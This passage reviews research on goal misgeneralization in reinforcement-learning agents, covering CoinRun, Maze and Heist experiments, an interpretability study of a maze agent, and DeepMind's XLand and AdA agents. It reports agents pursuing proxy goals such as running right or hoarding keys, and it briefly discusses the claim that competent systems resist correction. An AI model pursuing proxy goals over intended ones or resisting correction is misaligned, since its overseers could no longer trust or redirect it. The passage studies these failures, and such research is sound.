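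*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that penalizing networks for complexity also raises final scores on new levels in three Procgen games and speeds up learning in a fourth. But PPO, which most of this work uses for training, still produces agents with significant gaps in all sixteen games, according to *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

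A small gap can also mean that agents haven't learned their training levels well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight of the games for only 8 million steps and compared them with a player that presses buttons at random. In CoinRun, the trained agents got the coin in 57% of new levels, and random play got it in about a third. The agents' gap was almost zero, but only because they were equally mediocre on the levels they had trained on.

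The results were worse in Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects keys to reach a locked-up gem. On new levels, the agents did no better than random play. Keshari then trained for longer (25 million steps) and changed some other settings. The score on training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the score on new levels was 3.00, still no better than the 3.15 for random play.

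Whether an agent counts as skilled or as a capability failure can depend on how the experimenter has it choose actions. In Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, Keshari's agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities. When he made the same networks always take the most probable action, they scored below random play. This may be because an agent that slightly prefers a useless move then repeats it indefinitely.

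### Why the standard score cannot separate skill from goal

In all these tests, the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. The layout changes, but the rule for the reward and everything that reliably goes with the reward stay the same. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far right in both the training and test levels.

An agent that solves 98% of new levels can therefore survive and reach the end. Its goal could be the coin, the end of the level, or the wall behind the coin, and its score would be the same in each case. Its failures don't help much to identify the goal either, because an agent that misses the coin in a standard level has nearly always died or got stuck on the way, which would stop it from reaching any of the three.

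Other Procgen games have similar regularities. In Ninja, the mushroom that earns the reward is always at the end of the level. In Climber, the last platform always has a star. Jumper shows a compass that points to a carrot, so an agent might do well by following the needle without learning to recognize carrots. Maze is an exception because its cheese can be anywhere.

Cobbe and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure overfitting, so it makes sense to draw the training and test levels from the same source. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers have to change the levels so that the coin is not at the end.

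### Four games that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues did this for three Procgen games. They generally trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Procgen agents had needed only a tenth as many levels to close the gap, so these agents should have had robust skills. The researchers then tested the agents on altered levels without further training.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the character could reach, instead of next to the wall at the end of the level, the agents generally ran past it, dodging obstacles as before. The result was the same when they repeated the training with different random seeds, and when Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level.

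The number of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it is looking for them. In another replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that repeatedly chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Many coins evidently lie on or near the path to the end of the level, so an agent can pick them up without looking for them.

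The same experiment provides some evidence that the agents had the skill to get more coins. Armstrong and colleagues were testing their own algorithm, which finds different reward rules that fit the training data and lets a person choose between them. After a person chose the rule that rewarded getting the coin, they used it in place of real rewards to train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. This extra training was only 0.05% as long as the original training, but the agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. By Shah and colleagues' tuning test for capability, the original agent probably lacked the goal rather than the skill in at least some of the levels where it missed the coin.

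Langosco and colleagues changed Maze so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Each maze was new, so the agent had to find a new route to get there.

**The yellow gem.** In the first two games, the agent could rely on either an object's appearance or its location. In this third test, it could rely on either color or shape. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in its mazes. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem, doing so in 89% of 102 mazes, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

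Choosing the yellow object was correct if the designers wanted yellow things rather than lines, but training did not distinguish between those goals. The choice may also not reflect a general preference for color, since *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces such preferences to the color channel that a network happens to use to detect its goal.

**Keys and chests.** The last game is a modified Heist. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest it reaches. Only opening chests earns reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

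In a training level with two keys and four chests, the number of keys limits the reward, so an agent should collect every key, and once it has one it will soon come across a chest. In a test level with four keys and two chests, the last two keys are useless. The agents in the experiment still routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only show the keys it is carrying.

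This case is different because collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, even in training. An agent that collected keys but never visited a chest would have earned no reward. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The penalty for wasting time was also small. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour would reduce the value of the last chest by about 10%. Because there were few spare keys in training, an agent would rarely have lost even that much.

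### What makes a goal likely to go wrong

Langosco and colleagues propose two preconditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. There must be a proxy goal that goes along with the intended goal in training but parts from it in the new situation.

Without varied training levels, an agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes. It then has too little skill to pursue any goal, right or wrong. This happened to Procgen agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. A wrong goal can explain an agent's success in training only if pursuing that goal also earns reward there.

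Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because real tasks usually require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent could meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on its inductive bias, and they give two reasons to expect that bias to often favor a proxy.

First, a proxy can be simpler than the intended goal. Going right requires much less of an agent than recognizing the coin against many backgrounds and working out how to reach it. The picture in CoinRun is centered on the character, so in a long level the coin starts out of view, and even an agent pursuing the coin has to begin by going right. Once the coin appears, continuing to go right will usually get it.

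Second, a proxy can be denser, meaning that it gives the agent something to aim for more often. To open a chest, the agent must get a key and then reach the chest, while each key is an achievement on its own. An agent with limited experience can therefore make faster progress by valuing keys. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found that such agents often earn more of the true reward if designers train them on a proxy. Valuing the proxy can be a good strategy as long as the training conditions last.

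Their explanations fit the games, but they arrived at those explanations partly by looking at the games, and they did not vary simplicity or density separately. It would be more convincing to measure how simple or dense several proxies are and then predict which one an agent will learn.

Open-ended training is designed to meet the first precondition by giving agents a vast supply of varied tasks, so that their skills will work in new ones. But it does not necessarily remove the second. The 100,000 levels in CoinRun had different pits, platforms and monsters, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Another million levels from the same generator would have made the agent better at running and jumping, but would not have trained it to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end. The variation has to separate these two goals. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they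 placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels.

More tasks could therefore make this kind of failure more likely, up to the point where the additional tasks break the link between the proxy and the reward.

The games are also relevant to Soares's claim that nothing reliably pulls an agent toward its intended goal. In CoinRun and the maze with the cheese in the corner, two goals fit the training equally well, and the agents learned the unintended one. If there is a general pull toward the intended goal, it wasn't strong enough to prevent this. But Langosco and colleagues chose games where they thought agents would be likely to learn a proxy, so their results don't show how often agents learn the unintended goal when two goals fit the training equally well.

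### Is it a goal or only a habit?

A skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that they have much to do with goals. Perhaps the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a learned habit of pressing right and jumping over things. Or perhaps it would still get the coin if it noticed it, but its perception fails because it has only ever seen coins beside a wall and doesn't recognize one anywhere else.

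The distinction affects whether CoinRun is an example of goal misgeneralization. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" is a device. If that rule predicts the agent's behavior better than any goal does, the behavior does not meet their definition. It could still meet Shah and colleagues' definition, since the agent acts as it would if its goal were to reach the end.

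Langosco and colleagues investigated what the agent had learned by looking at the two parts that PPO trains, which share most of a network. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. The actor chooses what to do. Training compares what follows an action with what the critic expected, using a quantity called the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for situation s, and Q(s,a) is the return expected after taking action a in s. Training makes the actor more likely to take that action again if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. After training, the actor plays the game without the critic.

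The researchers first tested whether the critic valued the coin by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of an image most affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although they acknowledge, based on these maps, that the coin may have had some influence.

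So the critic seems to have learned to associate reward with the end wall, and the actor's goal might be to reach it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall, or come back after going through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent continued past it.

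The actor and the critic had thus learned different things from the same rewards. These never conflicted in training because going right always led to the wall, and the wall was always next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Correcting the critic after training would not be enough, because the actor would keep acting as it had learned to.

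This result rules out reaching the wall as the agent's goal, but it also makes the habit explanation more plausible. Going right forever is barely a goal. One can write a reward function that gives more points the further right the agent gets, but a habit of pressing right predicts the same behavior. An image in Armstrong and colleagues' study also suggests a habit. It shows their agent jumping up and down indefinitely at the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

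CoinRun also gives only limited support to the planner argument from Ngo and colleagues. The CoinRun agent's critic is somewhat like their planner's reward model, but the agent's actions don't follow the critic's value estimates. A better understanding of how the game works would not necessarily make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome, because there's no evidence that it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes.

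The evidence fits the perception explanation less well. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would reach the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even agents that had never seen a coin away from the end reached it more often than that. This suggests that seeing the coin had some effect on their behavior, even if they usually ran past it.

Armstrong and colleagues are more doubtful about any such effect. Over 50,000 levels, their agent's rate of getting the coin was 3.63 percentage points higher than that of the script that always moves right, a difference far too large to be chance. But they think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it survived long enough to run into more coins. The comparison with an invisible coin is better evidence on this point because it is meant to isolate the effect of the coin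 itself. Neither result suggests that getting the coin was a strong goal for the agent.

This kind of network can also learn to find coins in unusual places. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun study included a version of the game with several coins scattered over platforms, where agents sometimes had to retrace their steps. With enough varied levels and much longer training, the agents came reasonably close to the best possible play. Those agents had a memory and the ordinary CoinRun agents did not, but the comparison makes it likely that the ordinary agents neglected the coin because their training never required them to look for it.

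The habit explanation is also much weaker for the other games. No fixed direction leads to the top right corner of every maze, because the agent has to go around walls. The keys and the yellow gem appear in different places, so an agent that keeps reaching them by new routes is doing more than repeating a movement. Even if we call "approach keys" a habit, it is flexible enough to have most of what people mean by a goal when they predict behavior.

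### Inside a maze agent

Behavior alone leaves some doubt about what these agents respond to, so it helps to look inside one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, this agent's cheese had been somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right, rather than always in exactly the same place.

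The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. In others it passed the turn to the cheese and went toward the corner, and in a few it went to neither. The same network therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different mazes.

The agent's choices were partly predictable. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted correctly 82.4% of the time by using three distances: from the cheese to the top right corner, and from the dividing point to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. Greater distances made the agent less likely to go for the cheese.

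Straight-line distance should not matter to an ideal planner. If the cheese is just behind a wall but 40 steps away, only the 40 steps count. Yet this agent was apparently more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for path length. They are more confident that path length affects the agent's choice than that straight-line distance does, but if both do, the agent's pursuit of cheese depends partly on how near the cheese is, regardless of the route.

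They then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected these grids and found 11 channels whose activity matched the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, the active spot on the grid moved with it.

Activity that tracks the cheese's location might not affect the agent's behavior, so the researchers tested this by replacing the activity in these 11 channels with activity from other mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore seem to affect behavior mainly by indicating where the cheese is, though the changes in the same-place test show that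 they also carry other information.

Mini and colleagues could even redirect the agent by raising a single number out of 32,768, one point on one channel's grid. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is strong evidence against both of the skeptic's explanations for this agent. Its network detects cheese in places where cheese never appeared in training, and its behavior is flexible enough to follow a target that the researchers moved by hand.

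The control was only partial, and redirecting the agent became harder the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find. The agent seems to have a strong tendency to head for the corner and a separate attraction to cheese that can override that tendency.

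That makes this agent's goal harder to state than the definitions suggest. Langosco and colleagues' formula treats goals as rival explanations, but this agent seems to have two goals at once, and the layout of the maze helps determine which one it pursues. An experimenter might conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal after testing only mazes with nearby cheese, and that it had not after testing only mazes with distant cheese.

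These findings don't necessarily apply to the agent that always had its cheese in the corner. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze agents, with cheese regions ranging from one square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues found that the agents with the two smallest regions, one square and two by two, did not pursue cheese outside the top right area. The agent with the five-by-five region often did, although it had also never seen cheese outside that area in training. A little variation in the cheese's position may have made the cheese worth tracking without stopping the agent from heading for the corner.

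## How far did the skills and goals of the XLand agents carry?

The Procgen agents had to learn their goal from rewards alone, and in CoinRun the rewards were consistent with both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Designers can instead include a description of the goal in the agent's observations. If the description and the reward change together from task to task, an agent that ignores the description will often get no reward. Researchers call agents that are given their goal this way goal-conditioned.

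In 2021 DeepMind trained goal-conditioned agents on millions of generated tasks in a simulated 3D environment called XLand. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) that the agents could play games they had never trained on, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The project resembles Soares's fictional lab OpenMind, though the XLand agents are much less capable than the systems he imagined.

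### Worlds, players and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the other players, called co-players. The world is a landscape of floors at different heights, joined by ramps. A program generates the landscape and scatters black, purple and yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it. A nine-by-nine-tile world can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Players see the world in first person and can pick things up. Each also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position. The controls and the laws of physics never change.

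DeepMind built the goals from predicates, which are statements about the world that are either true or false at any moment. XLand has 212 of them, made from four relations: near (no more than one meter apart), on, see and hold. A goal can require several predicates at once, including negated ones, and it can offer several such combinations as options, any one of which is enough to meet the goal. Three options of three predicates each allow more than 10¹⁸ goals.

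Consider this goal:

(hold a purple sphere **and** be near a yellow cube) **or** (the black pyramid is on the orange floor)

Its reward in state s is:

r(s) = max( min(φ₁(s), φ₂(s)), φ₃(s) )

Here φ₁ is 1 when the agent is holding a purple sphere, φ₂ is 1 when it is near a yellow cube, and φ₃ is 1 when the pyramid is on the orange floor. Each is 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when φ₁ and φ₂ are both 1, and the maximum is 1 when either that minimum or φ₃ is 1. The agent earns one point for every step in which r(s) is 1. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, so an agent that takes 300 steps to put the pyramid on the orange floor and then leaves it there scores about 600.

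Hide and seek needs only two short goals, one for the seeker to see the hider and one for the hider to stay out of the seeker's sight. Each player knows its own goal but not anyone else's.

At every step the agent receives a small camera image, some information about its movement and whatever it is holding, and its goal. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) calls the goal a text description, but the network receives a table of codes for the predicates and how they combine. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the agent does not receive the reward as an input, so it has to infer from its observations whether it has achieved its goal.

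### How DeepMind trained the agents

The agent's network keeps a summary of what the agent has observed, which contains no information about the goal. A goal-attention module uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of this memory. It does this separately for the whole goal and for each of the goal's options, and estimates how much reward the agent would get in each case. If the estimate for an option is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal, the agent acts as if that option were its goal.

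This design relies on a simple fact about ideal play:

V\*(g) ≥ V\*(gᵢ) for every option gᵢ of the goal g

V\* is the best possible expected return. A perfect player with several ways to earn reward does at least as well as a perfect player limited to one of them.

In one episode, an agent was about to take a black pyramid to the orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Another option in its goal was to put the pyramid near a yellow sphere. Its estimate for that option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the project, argues that this is much less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind had built the handling of "or" into the network, so the agent didn't have to learn what it means to have alternatives.

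**The task filter.** Most randomly generated tasks are a poor source of learning because they are too hard or too easy. DeepMind therefore tested each proposed task by having the agent play it ten times and a player that acts at random play it ten times. The task entered training only if it passed three tests:

1. The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent usually beats the random player by some margin, so what it does makes a difference.
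3. The random player's average score is low, so the task isn't trivial.

Stooke and colleagues give possible thresholds. The filter might reject a task if the agent scores over 450 in any of its ten attempts, if the agent ever fails to beat the random player by two points, or if the random player averages five points or more.

The thresholds also changed during training. DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another across several measures and clearly better overall, a copy of it with small random changes to its thresholds replaced the weaker agent. In one comparison, removing the filter cut the agents' scores on the games they found hardest by about 65%. Such a filter might also affect which goals agents learn, but DeepMind used it to keep them improving.

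**Self reward-play.** An untrained agent rarely achieves anything that earns reward. Even when it does, it has a reason to stop experimenting, because its next move could undo the success. For the first two rounds of training, DeepMind therefore used a different reward:

|r(now) − r(one step ago)|

This reward gives the agent a point whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or from satisfied to unsatisfied. An agent whose goal is to bring a cube near a sphere can earn one point by putting them together, another by separating them, and so on. It learns to change things, but also to undo the stated goal as often as it achieves it.

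DeepMind trained five generations of agents. In each generation after the first, new networks spent their first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation, then continued without it. They imitated that agent only when the last step had earned no reward, so they could copy how it reached a goal without copying what it did afterward. This mattered because the first two generations had learned to undo their successes, whereas the last three trained on the ordinary reward.

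According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. These included about 700,000 games (combinations of goals) in 4,000 worlds.

### How well did the agents do in new tasks?

The main test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with seven co-players. The agents had not trained on any of these worlds or games. Stooke and colleagues also excluded training games that matched a test game with the colors swapped.

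Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, since a perfect player might score 850 in one and 50 in another. The researchers therefore divided the agent's score in each game by the best score they could get from a mixture of trained agents. A normalized score of 100% means that the agent matched this reference, not that it played perfectly. The results on the test set were:

| Measure | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
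|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least some reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalized score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalized score, median | 79% | 112% |

A 10th percentile of 82% means the final agent scored at least that much in 90% of games. This is better evidence of broad skill than the 95% figure, because a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as "some reward".

The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible. Nearly all required the agent to make an uncooperative co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a bug had put the object out of reach. The agent got some reward in every generated test task that a human could have solved.

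Stooke and colleagues also hand-wrote 42 tasks that they kept out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on these tasks. No agent can score more than 900, so this was at least 65% of the best possible score. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent moved somewhat randomly to hide, while the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker and often kept a raised platform between them. In capture the flag, the fourth-generation agent often took the opponent's cube but couldn't find its way home, while the fifth-generation agent usually could.

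These games were partly familiar to the agents. Stooke and colleagues point out that in training the agents sometimes had the goal of seeing the other player, while that player was trying to do something other than hide. The agents had not played a game that paired a seeker with a hider. The final agents also knew the predicates well. Even if each of the 700,000 training games had given the agent only one predicate, the average predicate would have come up in about 3,300 games.

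The agents had also learned tactics that were not specific to any one game. In one task, an agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly until, after about 50 seconds, they happened to satisfy the goal. It then looked at them again and stopped rearranging, although it had no reward signal to indicate success.

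One commenter under *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, a forum post about the announcement, thought that trying things until something works was less impressive than planning ahead. The commenter added that success is fairly easy to recognize in XLand, where a few lines of ordinary code check for it to compute the reward. Another replied that it is hard for agents to learn to use this tactic on the right objects, to use it only when they have no better idea, and to stop as soon as it works.

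The tactic supports Soares's premise that many different tasks teach some of the same lessons, since it would be useful for almost any XLand goal and nobody programmed it. But the support is limited to XLand, where the laws of physics are always the same, as the first commenter also pointed out. An agent can learn how a sphere rolls or how far it can throw a slab and rely on that in every task.

### Did the agents learn to build ramps?

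The best evidence that skills carried beyond the training distribution comes from a world where the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. Every training world had a way up, so the agent had never faced this problem. It walked around looking for a route and then began throwing objects. One slab landed with its end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab there with its gadget, walked up it, and reached the pyramid.

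A forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, called this the project's most impressive result but raised the possibility that DeepMind had picked out a lucky episode. It pointed out that the agent never scored in "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-written task in which it had to use objects to reach a higher floor.

The two results may be compatible. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent failed at the hand-written tasks that required several ramps to climb several floors. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* infers that "Tool Use Climb 1" was one of them. DeepMind's videos show the agent using objects in several ways to reach the same pyramid, so its success was probably not a single stroke of luck. But DeepMind acknowledges that such behavior often looks accidental, even though it happens consistently. The agents seem to have learned to throw objects and make use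 of a good result, which can produce one ramp but is unlikely to produce several.

### Where skills broke down

The final agent never scored in six of the 42 hand-written tasks, though a human could easily do all six, according to *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*. The claim that the agent got some reward wherever a human could therefore holds for the generated test tasks but not for the hand-written ones. The six were the climbing task, one where the agent could see a cube but couldn't walk straight to it, one with a wide chasm, and three that involved steering a co-player.

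In the chasm task, the agent had to get near an object on the other side, which required building a ramp across. It fell in and couldn't get out. In training, an agent that fell off a ledge could always get back, because the generator never made a place without an exit. Stooke and colleagues say the failure suggests "that agents assume that they cannot get trapped". But an agent could behave this way without assuming anything, since stepping off ledges had never done it lasting harm in training. In a version with a narrower gap, the agent got some reward.

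This failure has a similar cause to the one in CoinRun, where the coin never moved during training. The XLand generator always provided a way out, so the agents learned a way of moving that was safe only when there was one. These regularities in training led to a wrong goal in CoinRun and a bad skill in XLand. Training on 3.4 million XLand tasks did not help, because every one of them had a way out.

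The chasm case is therefore evidence against the unqualified claim that capabilities generalize further than goals. The agent probably fell in while heading for the object, in which case it still had its goal but no longer had the skill to reach it. Such cases are usually hard to recognize, but here the goal is in the agent's input, and the agent had followed similar goals in thousands of other tasks. We still can't be certain that it was pursuing the goal when it fell, but the evidence that it was is much stronger than for an agent that jitters in a corner.

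One such case doesn't show that skills generally fail before goals do. Stooke and colleagues wrote many of these tasks to test physical and social skills in unusual situations, so the tasks were much more likely to reveal a missing skill than a wrong goal. Comparing the six failures with the number of goal failures wouldn't help either, because none of the 42 tasks was designed to produce a goal failure.

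The tasks with a co-player show how hard it can be to tell whether an agent lacks a skill. In "Make Follow Easy", the co-player follows the agent, and the agent gets reward when the co-player is on a certain floor. The agent only has to walk there and wait, but it can't see the co-player's goal, so it would first have to discover that the co-player follows it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent did not experiment with the co-player's behavior, although it had experimented readily with cubes.

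Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent on this task for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes, and it learned to lead the co-player to the floor reliably. This was only 0.05% of the 200 billion steps it had already trained for, so the original agent may count as capable of this task by Shah and colleagues' tuning test. But before this training it never scored, and Stooke and colleagues do not describe it as competently pursuing some other goal, so its failure doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization. Whether it is a capability failure depends on how much tuning counts as a little.

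The same extra training helped in every hand-written task on which the researchers tried it. Measured against the upper limit of 900 points, the average scores on these tasks were:

| Agent | Share of upper limit |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

The zero-shot figure is well below the 65% average for all 42 tasks, so the selected tasks were evidently among the harder ones. Most agents that trained from scratch never got any reward on these tasks. The XLand agents had clearly learned a lot that was useful for them, even where it was not enough to do well at first.

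We learn less about goals from the extra training. It used one task at a time with a fixed goal, so an agent could have improved while ignoring its goal input. High scores on those tasks therefore don't show whether the agent would still have followed a different goal afterward.

### What happened when the goal changed?

During training, an agent had the same goal for the whole episode. Stooke and colleagues tested whether it would follow a new goal introduced partway through. They took 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals and lengthened the episodes by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps and another for the remaining 900. Only the second part counted toward its score, and the co-players stood still throughout.

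For comparison, the researchers repeated the test but erased the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode were starting. The agent that kept its memory scored almost exactly as well as the one whose memory was erased, so the first goal apparently had no lasting effect on what the agent did under the second.

An agent that settled into a routine at the start of each episode would have done badly in this test. CoinRun agents can't be tested this way, because nothing in their input can specify a goal other than the coin. The high scores on the main test set also suggest that the XLand agents followed their stated goals, since an agent that always went for purple cubes would fail in most tasks that didn't involve them. A good score across many XLand tasks therefore requires an agent to act on its stated goal as well as be skilled.

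But the goal-switching result depends heavily on the network's design. The agent's memory is built without any information about the goal, so the old goal isn't stored there. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this separation may be why the agent adapts so easily to a new goal. A network that mixed its goal into its memory might adapt more slowly, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more slowly.

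The goals in this test were also the simplest kind, each consisting of a single predicate. The 212 predicates and their negations allow only 424 such goals, and an agent that had played 700,000 games had almost certainly trained on many of them. The agent was therefore probably familiar with the goals, even though the change of goal was new to it. The main test set is better evidence that the agents could follow new goals, because it included goals that combined up to three options of up to three predicates each.

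The result also has little bearing on Soares's claim that competent systems will resist correction. The agent received no warning that its goal would change and had no way to prevent it. If it had preferred to keep its first goal, it could have done nothing except perhaps ignore the new one, and ignoring its stated goal would have reduced its reward throughout training.

### Could the agents tell when they had succeeded?

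The agent that stopped moving the cubes seemed to recognize that it had achieved its goal. To see whether this was generally true, Stooke and colleagues recorded activity inside the network at 180,000 moments in test tasks and used an algorithm to sort similar patterns into 900 groups. They then checked whether they could tell from a moment's group alone if the agent was earning reward then. They counted the information as present if they could do this with at least 80% accuracy, giving equal weight to rewarded and unrewarded moments.

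The network's activity indicated when the agent was in a rewarding state and when it had correctly judged all the predicates in the option it had satisfied. But it did not indicate whether the agent had correctly judged every predicate in its goal, including those in options it wasn't pursuing. The agent seems to have kept track mainly of what mattered to its current option.

This is good evidence that the agents could recognize success, but DeepMind had trained them to do so quite directly. Besides rewarding the agents, it trained the network to predict which of the goal's predicates were true. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* says this "feels like cheating", because it would be impossible with a much richer language for goals. Training also pushed the network's estimates of future reward to agree with those of another part of the system, which did receive the previous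 step's reward as input.

Recognizing success is also a skill, and an agent can have it without pursuing success. The internal signal is evidence about the agents' goals only when combined with their behavior, such as moving cubes around until the signal would have appeared and then leaving them alone.

### Choices the stated goal left open

When an agent can satisfy a goal in several ways, training may teach it to prefer one. Stooke and colleagues saw this in a game where an agent could put either a purple sphere or a yellow sphere on the orange floor. Its co-player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far away, and either would earn the agent the same reward.

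The researchers saved 13 versions of the final-generation agent at different points in training and had each play against all the others. When a version played against a copy of itself, later versions chose the purple sphere more often, which avoided a conflict over the yellow one. This did not necessarily earn them more reward. The agents had never trained against these opponents and could not see the co-player's goal.

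The agents may have carried over a habit from other games in which competing for an object put them at a disadvantage. This is plausible because the task filter had increasingly selected competitive games with strong opponents. But the researchers ran this test in only one world, where the purple sphere was always in the same place, so the agents may partly have preferred its color or position. Whatever the reason, the agents had acquired a tendency that their stated goal did not call for. It was harmless here because both choices satisfied the goal.

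### What might the agents have learned instead?

The intended goal of a goal-conditioned agent is to bring about whatever its current goal description specifies. XLand makes many simple proxy goals unlikely. A purple cube can be anywhere, and it can earn reward in one task and none in the next, so an agent that always went to the same place or sought the same object would not earn reward consistently.

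Other proxies could have survived. Suppose an agent whose goal is to be near a purple cube has learned to seek a close-up view of one. In training, an agent with that view would nearly always have been near a purple cube. An experimenter could separate the two by putting a large picture of a purple cube on a wall and a real one around the corner. This kind of error is plausible because the Heist agents in Procgen sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach pictures of keys. None of the XLand tests separated the stated goal in this way from something that had always accompanied it.

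Testing goals with unfamiliar parts would also be useful. The test goals used only colors, shapes and relations that the agents had trained on. Slabs were in the worlds but never in a goal, so an experimenter could have asked an agent to hold one. But if the agent had picked up a cube instead, we would not know whether it had the wrong goal or didn't understand the new code for "slab".

A commenter on the forum post about the announcement wrote that the agents seemed to use the goal description only as information about how to get reward, and thought this approach would not produce agents that accept correction. In XLand, the program always computes the reward from the stated goal, so doing what the description says and getting reward require the same behavior in training, and good scores on new tasks are equally consistent with either aim.

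The XLand agents could hardly have acted on the difference anyway, because they didn't see their reward and so couldn't find out during an episode that it had stopped matching the description. DeepMind removed this limitation in XLand 2.0, where the later agent AdA observes its reward as it plays.

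## Does seeing its reward let an agent correct its goal?

An agent that never observes its reward, like the original XLand agents, gets no sign during an episode that it has learned the wrong goal. Designers can include each step's reward in the agent's next observation. If the agent also has a memory, it could notice partway through an episode that it is getting zero or negative reward and try something else.

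DeepMind built two agents that observe their reward in this way. AdA (Adaptive Agent) learns the hidden rules of new tasks by trial and error, about as quickly as people do. MEDAL-ADR learns a route by following a partner. When researchers gave MEDAL-ADR a partner that led it the wrong way, it kept following the partner, even though its input showed that it was losing points.

### What AdA has to work out

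*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) trained AdA in XLand 2.0, a revised version of XLand. Its goals are simpler than XLand's. Each is one statement that the agent has to make true or false, such as "the player is holding a black cube". The difficulty comes from production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. One rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple pyramid when they come within a meter of each other. The rules differ from task to task, and the agent may see all of a rule, part of it, or only that a rule exists. The environment allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

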